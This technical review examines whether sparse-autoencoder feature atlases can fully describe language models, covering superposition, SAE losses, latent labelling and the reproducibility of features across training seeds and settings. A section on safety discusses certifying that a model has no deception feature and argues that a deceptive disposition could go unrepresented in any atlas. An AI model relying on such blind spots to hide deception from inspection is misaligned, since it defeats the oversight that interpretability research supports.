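# The limits of a single sparse-autoencoder feature atlas for interpreting language models

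## What is a feature atlas, and what would make one sufficient?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can understand. These parts are called latents, or features. Researchers label them ("Korean text", "legal disclaimers") and often publish the labelled collection as a kind of atlas. A reader can then look up which latents are active at a given word to see what the model represents there. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms neural networks have learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) ranks sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as the field's most popular way of decomposing a network without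 deciding beforehand what to look for.

A feature atlas of this kind comes from training a sparse autoencoder. Training it again, or with different settings, produces a somewhat different atlas, and the procedure gives no way to tell which is correct. How much this matters depends on how the atlas is used. Someone who wants one good example of a model tracking bugs in code needs far less from an atlas than someone who wants to certify that the model cannot represent a certain plan.

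### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In some layers each number passes separately through a nonlinear function, and the unit that produces the number is called a neuron. Many neurons seem to be "polysemantic", meaning that they stand for more than one thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

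The usual response is to look for concepts in directions rather than in single neurons. An activation of *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space, where each neuron is one axis but a concept may lie along any direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when concepts add up. If two concepts have directions d₁ and d₂ and are present with strengths a₁ and a₂, the activation is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. The classic hint that representations work this way came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen".

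A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions. Each active concept then looks a little like several others, but this interference stays low as long as the concepts are sparse, meaning rarely present, because two that overlap will seldom appear together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that had to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were present most of the time, it represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones at overlapping angles. Elhage and colleagues said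 it was "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

Superposition is still the standard explanation of polysemantic neurons, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, presents it as such. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped to establish that explanation, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread the early examples. The most famous is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that fires for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. On the new reading, the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to an MIT Technology Review account relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026). In Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) had one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning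 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Chris Potts of Stanford, according to *Media Monitor*, thinks Cammarata's essay amounts to little more than a hunch. If Cammarata is right, much of the original reason for using SAEs disappears, though they might still be useful because combinations of neurons could be readable too.

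### From activation to code and back

Suppose that a model does store concepts as overlapping directions. Finding them, with only the activations to go on, is the SAE's task. An encoder turns the activation x into a code f, with one number per latent, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and σ is a function that never returns a negative number and sets most entries to zero. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the columns together are the dictionary. It usually has many more columns than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues, who worked on a layer of 512 neurons, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. Training adjusts E, D, b and c so as to make this loss small:

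L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that use too many latents, and λ sets how heavily. (Some versions add a third term that revives latents which have stopped firing.)

As a toy example, suppose a layer has two neurons and its SAE has three latents, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), labelled "Korean text", d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), labelled "HTTP request", and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), labelled "citation". The first neuron's value alone does not distinguish an HTTP request from a citation, because both push it to −0.6. Suppose also that the rows of E are the same three directions, b and c are zero, and σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the activation is x = (2, 0.5), its products with the three directions are 2, −0.8 and −1.6, so the code is f = (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns x̂ = (2, 0). The squared error is 0.25.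 With S as the sum of the entries of the code (the L1 norm) and λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. The atlas's description of the activation is therefore "Korean text, strength 2", which omits the 0.5 on the second neuron.

In this dictionary 1.2d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, so the codes (2, 0, 0) and (3.2, 1, 1) decode to the same point. The first code means "Korean text only", and the second means "Korean text, an HTTP request and a citation all at once". Their reconstruction error is the same, so the objective favors the first only because its penalty is lower (0.2 against 0.52). Interpreting the point as Korean text alone therefore assumes that the sparser description is the true one. When overlapping concepts really do occur together, the toy SAE can underestimate their strengths. An HTTP request and a citation, each at strength 1, produce x = (−1.2, 0), and the encoder outputs 0.72 for each.

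The L1 penalty also makes latents weaker than they should be. In the first example, changing the code from 2 to 1.95 would slightly lower the loss, because the penalty would fall by more than the error would rise. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives this tension between sparsity and accurate reconstruction as the motive for the more recent designs. The original ReLU SAE uses the L1 penalty and fixes every column of D at length one, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the code and scaling up the decoder. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of each code. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of activations, k per activation on average, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, sets values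 below it to zero, leaves the rest unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents (L0) instead of the sum of their values. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, which makes the broad latents in the small dictionaries less likely to split into narrower ones.

### How latents get labels, and where people find them

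A trained dictionary is a table of unnamed directions. To name a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires, and look for what they have in common. They usually use a dashboard, a page that shows those passages with the active tokens highlighted, along with the next tokens that the latent makes more or less likely.

A hundred thousand latents are too many to describe by hand, so automated interpretation uses a language model. The model is given the passages and how strongly the latent fired on each, and it writes a short description. Leask and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this. Each description should then be tested by having a model that sees only the description predict where the latent will fire on new text. The description is scored by how well those predictions match where the latent actually fires. The description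 also depends heavily on which passages the model is given. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes on an SAE that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, objects to naming latents from their strongest examples, because the bridge is irrelevant most of the time that the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active.

In early work, Bricken and colleagues published the features of 90 dictionaries online but analyzed in detail only the 4,096 latents of a single run. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia hosts dashboards for many dictionaries, and its update posts list Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b in November 2025 and Gemma Scope 2 in January 2026. Most people who consult an atlas therefore did not train it, so they inherit someone else's choice of size, sparsity and training text,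 along with an arbitrary random seed.

### The hope of a full list

Some of the interest in such atlases comes from concerns about safety. Testing a model shows how it behaves on the tested examples, but a developer would like to know that it will never deliberately deceive anyone, even in situations that no test has covered. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a list of all of a model's features would be a big step towards such claims, because one could then say something about *every* unit of the computation. For example, one might claim that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, the chains of features through which a model arrives at its outputs. They saw that this would be a better claim than saying the model has no deception feature at all, since a model that knows about the world has to represent deception.

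Olah (2023) put the same thought more loosely in *Interpretability Dreams*, suggesting that a complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over", and so some understanding of all of the model's behaviour. Olah also called the idea vague and highly speculative. This caveat matters because critics of SAEs sometimes write as if the researchers they criticise had promised a complete set.

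### Four requirements

Leask and colleagues name three properties that a sufficient atlas would need, and call a set of units canonical if it has all three.

The set should be *unique*. If two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well but contain different units, the claim "the model has no feature for X" may be true of one dictionary and false of the other, and it is hard to see how it could then be a fact about the model. Dictionaries trained from different random seeds do differ.

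An atlas should be *complete*, because searching a partial list cannot show that a feature is absent. Existing dictionaries leave a lot out. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. However, a dictionary could be complete and still explain nothing if it were large enough to assign one latent to each activation in its training data.

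Hence the demand that the units be *atomic*, so that none of them breaks down into simpler ones. Sparsity does not secure this, and can work against it. Imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents suffice, and a blue square activates two of them. A bigger SAE can learn nine latents, one per combination, and a blue square then activates only one. By the lights of the penalty the nine are an improvement, although they hide the fact that the model handles colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues found something of this kind in an SAE trained on GPT-2, where a latent for Einstein decomposed into parts that included "scientist" and "famous person". (The opposite complaint, that broad latents split as dictionaries grow, is about the same missing standard for how fine a unit should be.)

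A dictionary could meet all three requirements and still describe something that plays no part in the model's computation, so a fourth requirement is that the model uses these units. Olah gives an example from vision. A layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes contains enough information to predict dog heads very well, so a researcher who looks for a dog-head direction there will find one, even if the network only assembles dog heads in the next layer. Training an SAE does not prevent this mistake, because the loss depends only on activations, not on what later layers do with them. Sharkey and colleagues add that activations are what the network's mechanisms operate on, so a list of directions among them does not yet describe the mechanisms. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoding,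 can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks whose weights are random. Such networks have learned nothing, so a readable latent alone is poor evidence that a trained model relies on that unit.

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They said they were agnostic, but they took the recurrence of similar features across models as a sign that features reflect something real.

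### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, who was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind at the time, has argued that the hope of a full list depends on a hypothesis that is probably false. Smith distinguishes the weak claim that models represent many things as directions from the strong claim that they represent everything this way. The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong claim with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If it were true, a big enough catalogue would describe the model completely. Each interpretable latent supports the weak claim but is very little evidence for the strong one, just as finding many English words of Latin origin would not show that all English words come from Latin. Sharkey and colleagues, who adopt this distinction, report that some studies have already shown the strong claim to be false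 for particular models. For instance, some concepts seem to lie along curves.

The assumption that each latent has a single meaning is also questionable. Smith doubts that the world has a natural division into simple concepts that a model could copy. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is any simpler. A computation may also need variables that correspond to nothing in its input or output. A loop counter in a program has a definite job, but a reader who saw only the texts on which it was high or low would struggle to identify it. Smith also reports latents in small Pythia models that marked a noun as singular or plural within one circuit, but looked more specific on dashboards compiled over a whole corpus. On this view, a latent's meaning depends on its use, and it may be a mistake to expect one label to hold everywhere.

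Smith's deepest objection, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer move A to move B because a search through very many continuations came out better for A. The preference appears somewhere as an explicit quantity, but the reasons for it may not appear in anything smaller than the whole system. If a language model's tendency to deceive were also a disposition produced by many small mechanisms and not represented anywhere, a catalogue of directions could omit it, however long the catalogue was.

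Programmers built AlphaZero's search procedure around its network, and Smith concedes that a literal tree search in a language model's weights would be surprising. The argument also doesn't identify a model in which something dangerous is tacit. Such an example isn't necessary, because anyone who offers a full list as a guarantee is relying on the strong hypothesis, and the guarantee fails if the list cannot rule out that something dangerous is tacit.

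### Useful or sufficient

None of this means that SAEs are a waste of time, as Smith also says. In Smith's terms, an existence proof requires less than an exhaustive guarantee. Bricken and colleagues consider a decomposition helpful if we can say when each feature is active and what it does downstream, and if the features account for a significant portion of what the layer does. A dictionary can meet these conditions without being unique, atomic or complete. Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs don't find canonical units, but they recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme still called SAEs "a valuable tool" in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

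Hardly anyone denies that one atlas can be useful. Most of the dispute is over whether one is sufficient, which takes different evidence to establish. Suppose that a latent fires when a model is about to give an answer it has marked as false, and that suppressing the latent changes the answer. That is a discovery about the model even if the next dictionary contains no such latent. Now suppose that a search through the atlas finds no such latent. This is evidence that the model has no such feature only to the extent that the atlas is the right list, is complete, and is in units that the model uses. Uniqueness is the easiest part to check because it takes no theory of what the true features are. One can train the same SAE twice, changing only the seed, and compare the results.

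## Do two training runs find the same features?

Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed usually share some of their latents but not all. Published estimates of the shared fraction range from under 2% to about 80%. The estimates vary partly because studies count shared latents differently, and partly because some training recipes produce much more reproducible SAEs than others.

### Matching two dictionaries

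The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one SAE has no particular relation to latent 500 in another. Shuffling the latents of a trained SAE, by moving each row of the encoder matrix along with its column of the decoder matrix, doesn't change the function it computes. A comparison of two dictionaries therefore has to start by finding each latent's counterpart.

The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose that two tiny SAEs, A and B, have three latents each, with these cosines between their decoder directions:

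| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| A3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Comparing latents by position uses only the cosines on the diagonal (0.10, 0.80 and 0.40), which makes the two dictionaries look quite different. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B. A1 and A2 both match B2, and A3 matches B1. All three cosines are at least 0.80, so the dictionaries look very similar, even though B2 is matched twice and B3 is not matched at all.

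One-to-one matching uses each latent once and picks the pairing with the highest total. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, for a total of 0.95 + 0.45 + 0.85 = 2.25. Pairing A2 with B2 instead would leave B3 for A1 and lower the total to 1.85. Three latents allow only six pairings, few enough to check by hand. For larger dictionaries, researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without trying them all.

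One-to-one matching gives every latent a partner, even if nothing in the other dictionary resembles it. Researchers therefore add a threshold, usually a cosine similarity of 0.7. In the example, A1 and A3 pass, while A2, at 0.45, is an orphan, so two thirds of dictionary A counts as shared. Nearest-neighbour matching with the same threshold would count all three latents as shared.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and two directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never come that close by chance. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives the average absolute cosine between random directions in 512 dimensions as about 0.035. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one of two trained dictionaries at random, which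 preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. No latent then had a match above 0.7. Passing this threshold is therefore good evidence that two latents are related, though not that they are the same.

### Shared latents and orphans

Paulo and Belrose (2025) made seed dependence a prominent issue with *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. An MLP is the part of a layer that contains its neurons. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the starting weights.

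The cosines of the matched pairs formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of pairs with little in common. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents separately by decoder direction and by encoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same counterpart in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents by this rule. Nearest-neighbour matching gave essentially the same figure, although the choice of method mattered in the toy table. For Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30%.

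Training more SAEs turns up only some of the missing counterparts. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more on Pythia, for nine in all, and about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight, so latents must differ greatly in how reproducible they are. The unmatched share also doesn't seem to be falling toward zero, because the curve that best fits the decline levels off above zero.

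The overlap between runs fell when the dictionary had more latents and when k, the number of latents active at once, was larger. It rose with longer training. Overlap was similar across the middle layers of the model and lower in the earliest layers and the last. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries, which helps explain why they found over 90% of latents shared between seeds. Paulo and Belrose observe that SAEs seem to diverge with scale, which counts against the hope that a big enough SAE will settle on the true list of features.

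The mismatch between runs matters more because many orphans are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose used automated interpretation to label every latent in two of the SAEs and scored each label on 200 passages. Latents that recurred in more runs had better labels on average, but many orphans had good ones too. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 (the average was 0.72). The algorithm paired it with a latent in the other SAE that had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose selected this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical. Still, someone who had only the second atlas could easily have missed a pattern that the first one labels well.

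Paulo and Belrose also warn about Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. The DeepMind team told them that every SAE in it started from the same random seed. Balagansky and colleagues had used the collection to match latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think their success probably depended on the shared seed. For the same reason, agreement between two Gemma Scope dictionaries may not show that the features they share are real.

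Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a universal list of the features the model uses. They attribute the disagreement between training runs to the loss function, which has many local optima, so different starting points lead to different solutions.

### The case that consistency is attainable

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) accept that different SAE training runs often find different features, but they reject pessimism about the problem. They argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and choose designs that score well on it. A revised version appeared at a computational linguistics conference as *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

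Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. It takes the best one-to-one matching M between two dictionaries of n latents and averages the cosines, ignoring their signs:

PW-MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)|, summed over the pairs (i, j) in M

On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached 0.82. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, they reached 0.79.

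These numbers are compatible with 42% and 30% because they measure something else. In the toy table, only two of the three latents are shared, but the PW-MCC is 2.25 / 3 = 0.75 because the orphan still contributes its 0.45. A PW-MCC of 0.80 therefore does not mean that 80% of the latents recur.

The difference in counting explains only part of the gap. Between two of Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. For the average to be 0.82, more than half of all the pairs must have exceeded 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's rule would remove some of these, because it also requires the encoders to match. Even so, the two SAEs were probably more alike than those in the earlier study.

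Differences in training would make the Pythia dictionaries more consistent. They had half as many latents, and k was only 20. They also described a different part of the model, the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Most importantly, Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each design and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. That is a fair way to show that high consistency is possible, but it doesn't show how consistent a dictionary is when its settings were chosen for some other reason, as they presumably were for most published atlases.

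A high PW-MCC seems to go with similar labels for the matched features. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both latents in a sample of matched pairs and rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 had an average rating of 8.28, and those below about 0.11 averaged 1.71.

A low score is harder to interpret, because two dictionaries can disagree even if both have found the right features. In one experiment with artificial data, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents to represent 80 true features. Each run recovered the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other only at 0.77. Because the SAE had more latents than it needed, several could fit the same true feature about equally well, and the runs settled on different ones. With real language models nobody knows the true features,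 so it is hard to tell whether two runs disagree for this harmless reason or because both have missed something.

### Ninety-six runs on one layer

An average over a whole dictionary doesn't show which latents to trust. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested individual latents by training 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and k = 64, and only the starting weights differed. They chose one SAE as the anchor and, for each of its latents, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. That count divided by 95 is the latent's reappearance probability. They called latents stable if they reappeared in at least 91 of the 95 runs and unstable if they reappeared in at most 4.

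The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so about 75% of latents would find a match in one other run. This is higher than the 42% for Pythia, but Gerasimov and colleagues used the easier test, which ignores the encoder. About half of the latents were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable. Training on more data reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In other models and layers, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 to 47% in a large dictionary for Pythia 160M.

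Stable and unstable latents also tend to respond to different things. The labels of unstable latents often concern spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable latents have labels like "the phrase 'no longer' and related negated continuations". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% of labels for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 examples of labels sorted into stable and unstable, and it then classified 88% of new latents correctly from their labels alone.

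They then tested how much each kind of latent matters by masking some of them, which means setting them to zero before the decoder rebuilds the activation. They compared masking N randomly chosen stable latents with masking 4N unstable ones. They masked four times as many unstable latents to compensate for the fact that these fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones) and less strongly. Masking the N stable latents reduced the explained variance much more than masking the 4N unstable ones, which barely reduced it. The pattern was the same when they put the resulting reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

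This is roughly what one would expect if training reliably finds the latents that reduce the loss most, while chance plays a larger role in which others it finds. It also makes the disagreement between seeds seem less serious, because most of an SAE's reconstruction comes from latents that nearly every run finds. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many latents still got labels that scored well, but hardly any were stable. Retraining can therefore reveal that a dictionary is meaningless even when its labels score well.

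### Different latents in the same subspace

A latent that does not reappear may be missing from the new dictionary, or the new dictionary may describe the same region of activation space with other directions. For example, one SAE might cover a three-dimensional subspace with latents along its three axes, while another covers it with three latents at other angles. A latent along the diagonal (1, 1, 1) has a cosine of only 0.58 with each axis, so it matches none of them. All three latents in each SAE could be orphans even though the two sets span the same space.

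Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability is of this kind. They first showed it can arise in artificial data with 100 true features, where 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the plane containing them was much more similar across runs than chance would predict.

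GPT-2 showed signs of the same pattern. The unstable latents were less spread out than the stable ones. Measured by effective rank, they filled 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable latents. They also filled much the same region from run to run. The main directions among one SAE's unstable latents accounted for another SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to identify unstable latents by their direction in one run worked almost as well in another.

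The analogy with the plane only goes so far. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so the unstable latents effectively fill some 450 to 500 of them, and it is less surprising for two runs to agree on a region that large than on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say themselves that they have not shown every unstable latent to arise in this way. But if they are even partly right, some statements about a model could be reproducible at the level of a subspace and not at the level of a latent, which is the level at which atlases have labels. (One possible reason is that some concepts need several dimensions, in which case no single choice of axes would be the correct one.)

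### How far the recipe matters

The studies disagree about which kind of SAE is most consistent. The table shows the PW-MCC that Song and colleagues report for each design at its most consistent setting, next to the share of stable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found with about 60 latents active per token. (Gated SAEs, which the table includes, decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.)

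| Design | PW-MCC, Pythia 160M | PW-MCC, Gemma 2 2B | Stable latents, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 | 81% |
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 52% |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 | 52% |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 | 62% |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 | not tested |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 | not tested |

The ReLU design comes last in both PW-MCC columns and first in the other column. Dead latents, which never fire, are a likely reason. They don't contribute to reconstruction, so training doesn't move them towards the same direction in two runs, and they lower the average similarity. Song and colleagues report many dead latents in their ReLU SAEs, where the most common similarity score was close to zero. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss term that revives dead latents. Their ReLU SAEs were stable, but at similar sparsity the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance,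 compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

The results of two studies of the third layer of Pythia 70M differ even more sharply. Both studies used TopK SAEs trained with three seeds. Lim and colleagues used 8,192 latents and found that, at k = 64, about 64% of the latents in one SAE had a match in both of the others. Jedryszek and Crook used 16,384 latents and values of k from 40 to 320. Fewer than 2% of their latents were shared under the strict rule, which requires encoder and decoder to agree, and fewer than 10% had a match above 0.7 on decoder directions alone.

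The larger dictionary presumably explains some of this, and the length of training may explain more. Among latents that matched either in both other runs or in neither, Lim and colleagues found that 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Stability can also depend heavily on k. With k = 256, most of their latents died, and only about 16% of the rest were stable.

Jedryszek and Crook raised their own percentage of shared latents from under 2% to about 35% by adding a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. At k = 40, the penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699. They suspect that it works mainly by finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE of about that size would learn similar latents. The percentage of shared latents therefore depends on the model and the training recipe, and neither 30% nor 80% holds for SAEs in general.

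Most of these percentages may also be somewhat too high. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every SAE on the same data in the same order, to isolate the effect of the starting weights. Lim and colleagues note that sharing the data order probably makes the runs easier to match. A second team retraining an SAE independently would probably shuffle the data differently, as well as using different starting weights.

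### Same direction, same function?

All of these comparisons match latents by their weights, not by when they fire or what they do. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the similarity of two latents' directions can be completely unrelated to whether they fire together, even in SAEs that reconstruct their activations perfectly. For example, two latents could add the same direction to the activation, giving them a cosine of 1, but never fire together because one fires only in news articles and the other only in fiction. Two latents could also always fire together but have perpendicular directions.

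In practice, matches seem better than this worst case. Lim and colleagues compared when each stable latent fired with when its counterpart did. The typical correlation was 0.90, while for the second-best match it was at most 0.03. The counterparts therefore responded to the same text as well as lying close together.

Matched latents may still differ in their effect on the model, and the best evidence on this comes from vision models. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent's contribution from a layer of an image model, did the same with its match from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. Li tested latents whether or not they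 had a close match, so many of the pairs that failed were not close matches to begin with.

A formula in the same paper shows how much a cosine of 0.7 leaves open. Let c be the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ the similarity of the two latents' firing (1 if they always fire in proportion) and r the strength of the second latent relative to the first. The squared difference between what they add to the layer, as a fraction of the first latent's contribution, is then

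1 + r² − 2rcρ

Li sets the limit at 0.25. With c = 0.7, the expression cannot go below 0.51, even if the two latents fire perfectly in sync and the second has the ideal strength. Reaching 0.25 requires a cosine of at least 0.87. Researchers studying language models may therefore be counting many latents as shared that would not be interchangeable in an experiment on the model. When Li fitted a rule to predict from the weights alone which pairs would meet the limit, the best cut-off for the decoder cosine was 0.96.

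### Rare latents and rare behaviour

Seeds disagree mostly about latents that have little effect in the masking test, but some of those latents could still be important. Gerasimov and colleagues averaged the effects over a large sample of text, and an average hides even a large effect if it is rare enough. Suppose a latent fires on one token in a million, and masking it raises the model's loss on that token by 1, a large amount. The average loss then rises by only 0.000001. The latent would look useless on this test even if it were the only sign that the model was about to do something dangerous.

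Runs also agree least on rare latents. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs from their TopK SAEs by how often they fired. The rarest, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Experiments with artificial data may explain this difference. When the dictionary was too small for all the features, common groups of features got more than their proportional share of the latents and rare groups got very few. Song and colleagues warn that researchers who prefer consistent features could overlook features for minority groups, low-resource languages or infrequent behaviours.

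Two findings limit this worry. Judging by their labels, most unstable latents respond to fragments of words, such as "Tro", and seem unlikely to conceal anything dangerous. Rarity is also not a reliable sign of instability. Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which latents would be stable, scoring each method by how often it ranked a stable latent above an unstable one (0.5 is chance). Firing frequency scored only 0.61, while a measure of how closely a latent's direction is surrounded by others in its own dictionary scored 0.82. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur.

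Neither point is conclusive. Gerasimov and colleagues labelled the latents from 2 million tokens of web text, in which a rare behaviour might never occur, and a latent that usually marks a word fragment could have another use that doesn't appear in the sample. Lim and colleagues left out latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, so their result doesn't cover the rarest ones. Unstable latents may also help with reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from latents that recurred across runs and trained it a little further, some drifted towards less reproducible directions, presumably because this improved the reconstruction.

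A more direct test would mask the unstable latents on text where a model does something rare and important, and check whether the behaviour changes. If it did, a researcher studying that behaviour with a single dictionary would be relying on latents that another seed might not have produced.

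## What changes with the dictionary's size, sparsity and training data?

An SAE's size, sparsity and training text also change the atlas, though researchers choose these deliberately and pick the seed arbitrarily. Peng and colleagues found that many latents persist across sizes and datasets. Other latents appear, split, merge or develop exceptions. Some of these effects follow from the loss function, so they would remain even if every seed gave the same dictionary.

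### Moving latents from a large dictionary to a small one

Some broad latents in a small dictionary split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 text (binary data written as ordinary characters) that became three latents in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII. If splitting were the only change, a small dictionary would be complete but coarse. Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to test whether larger dictionaries also add something new.

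Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They then copied latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error again. They call a copied latent a novel latent if it lowers the error and a reconstruction latent if it raises the error. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) and the small SAE reconstructs it as (1, 0), a squared error of 1. A copied latent that contributes (0, 1) removes the error because it carries information that the small SAE lacked. A copied latent that contributes (0.9, 0.1) raises the error to 1.62 because the small SAE already supplied most of that contribution, which is now counted twice.

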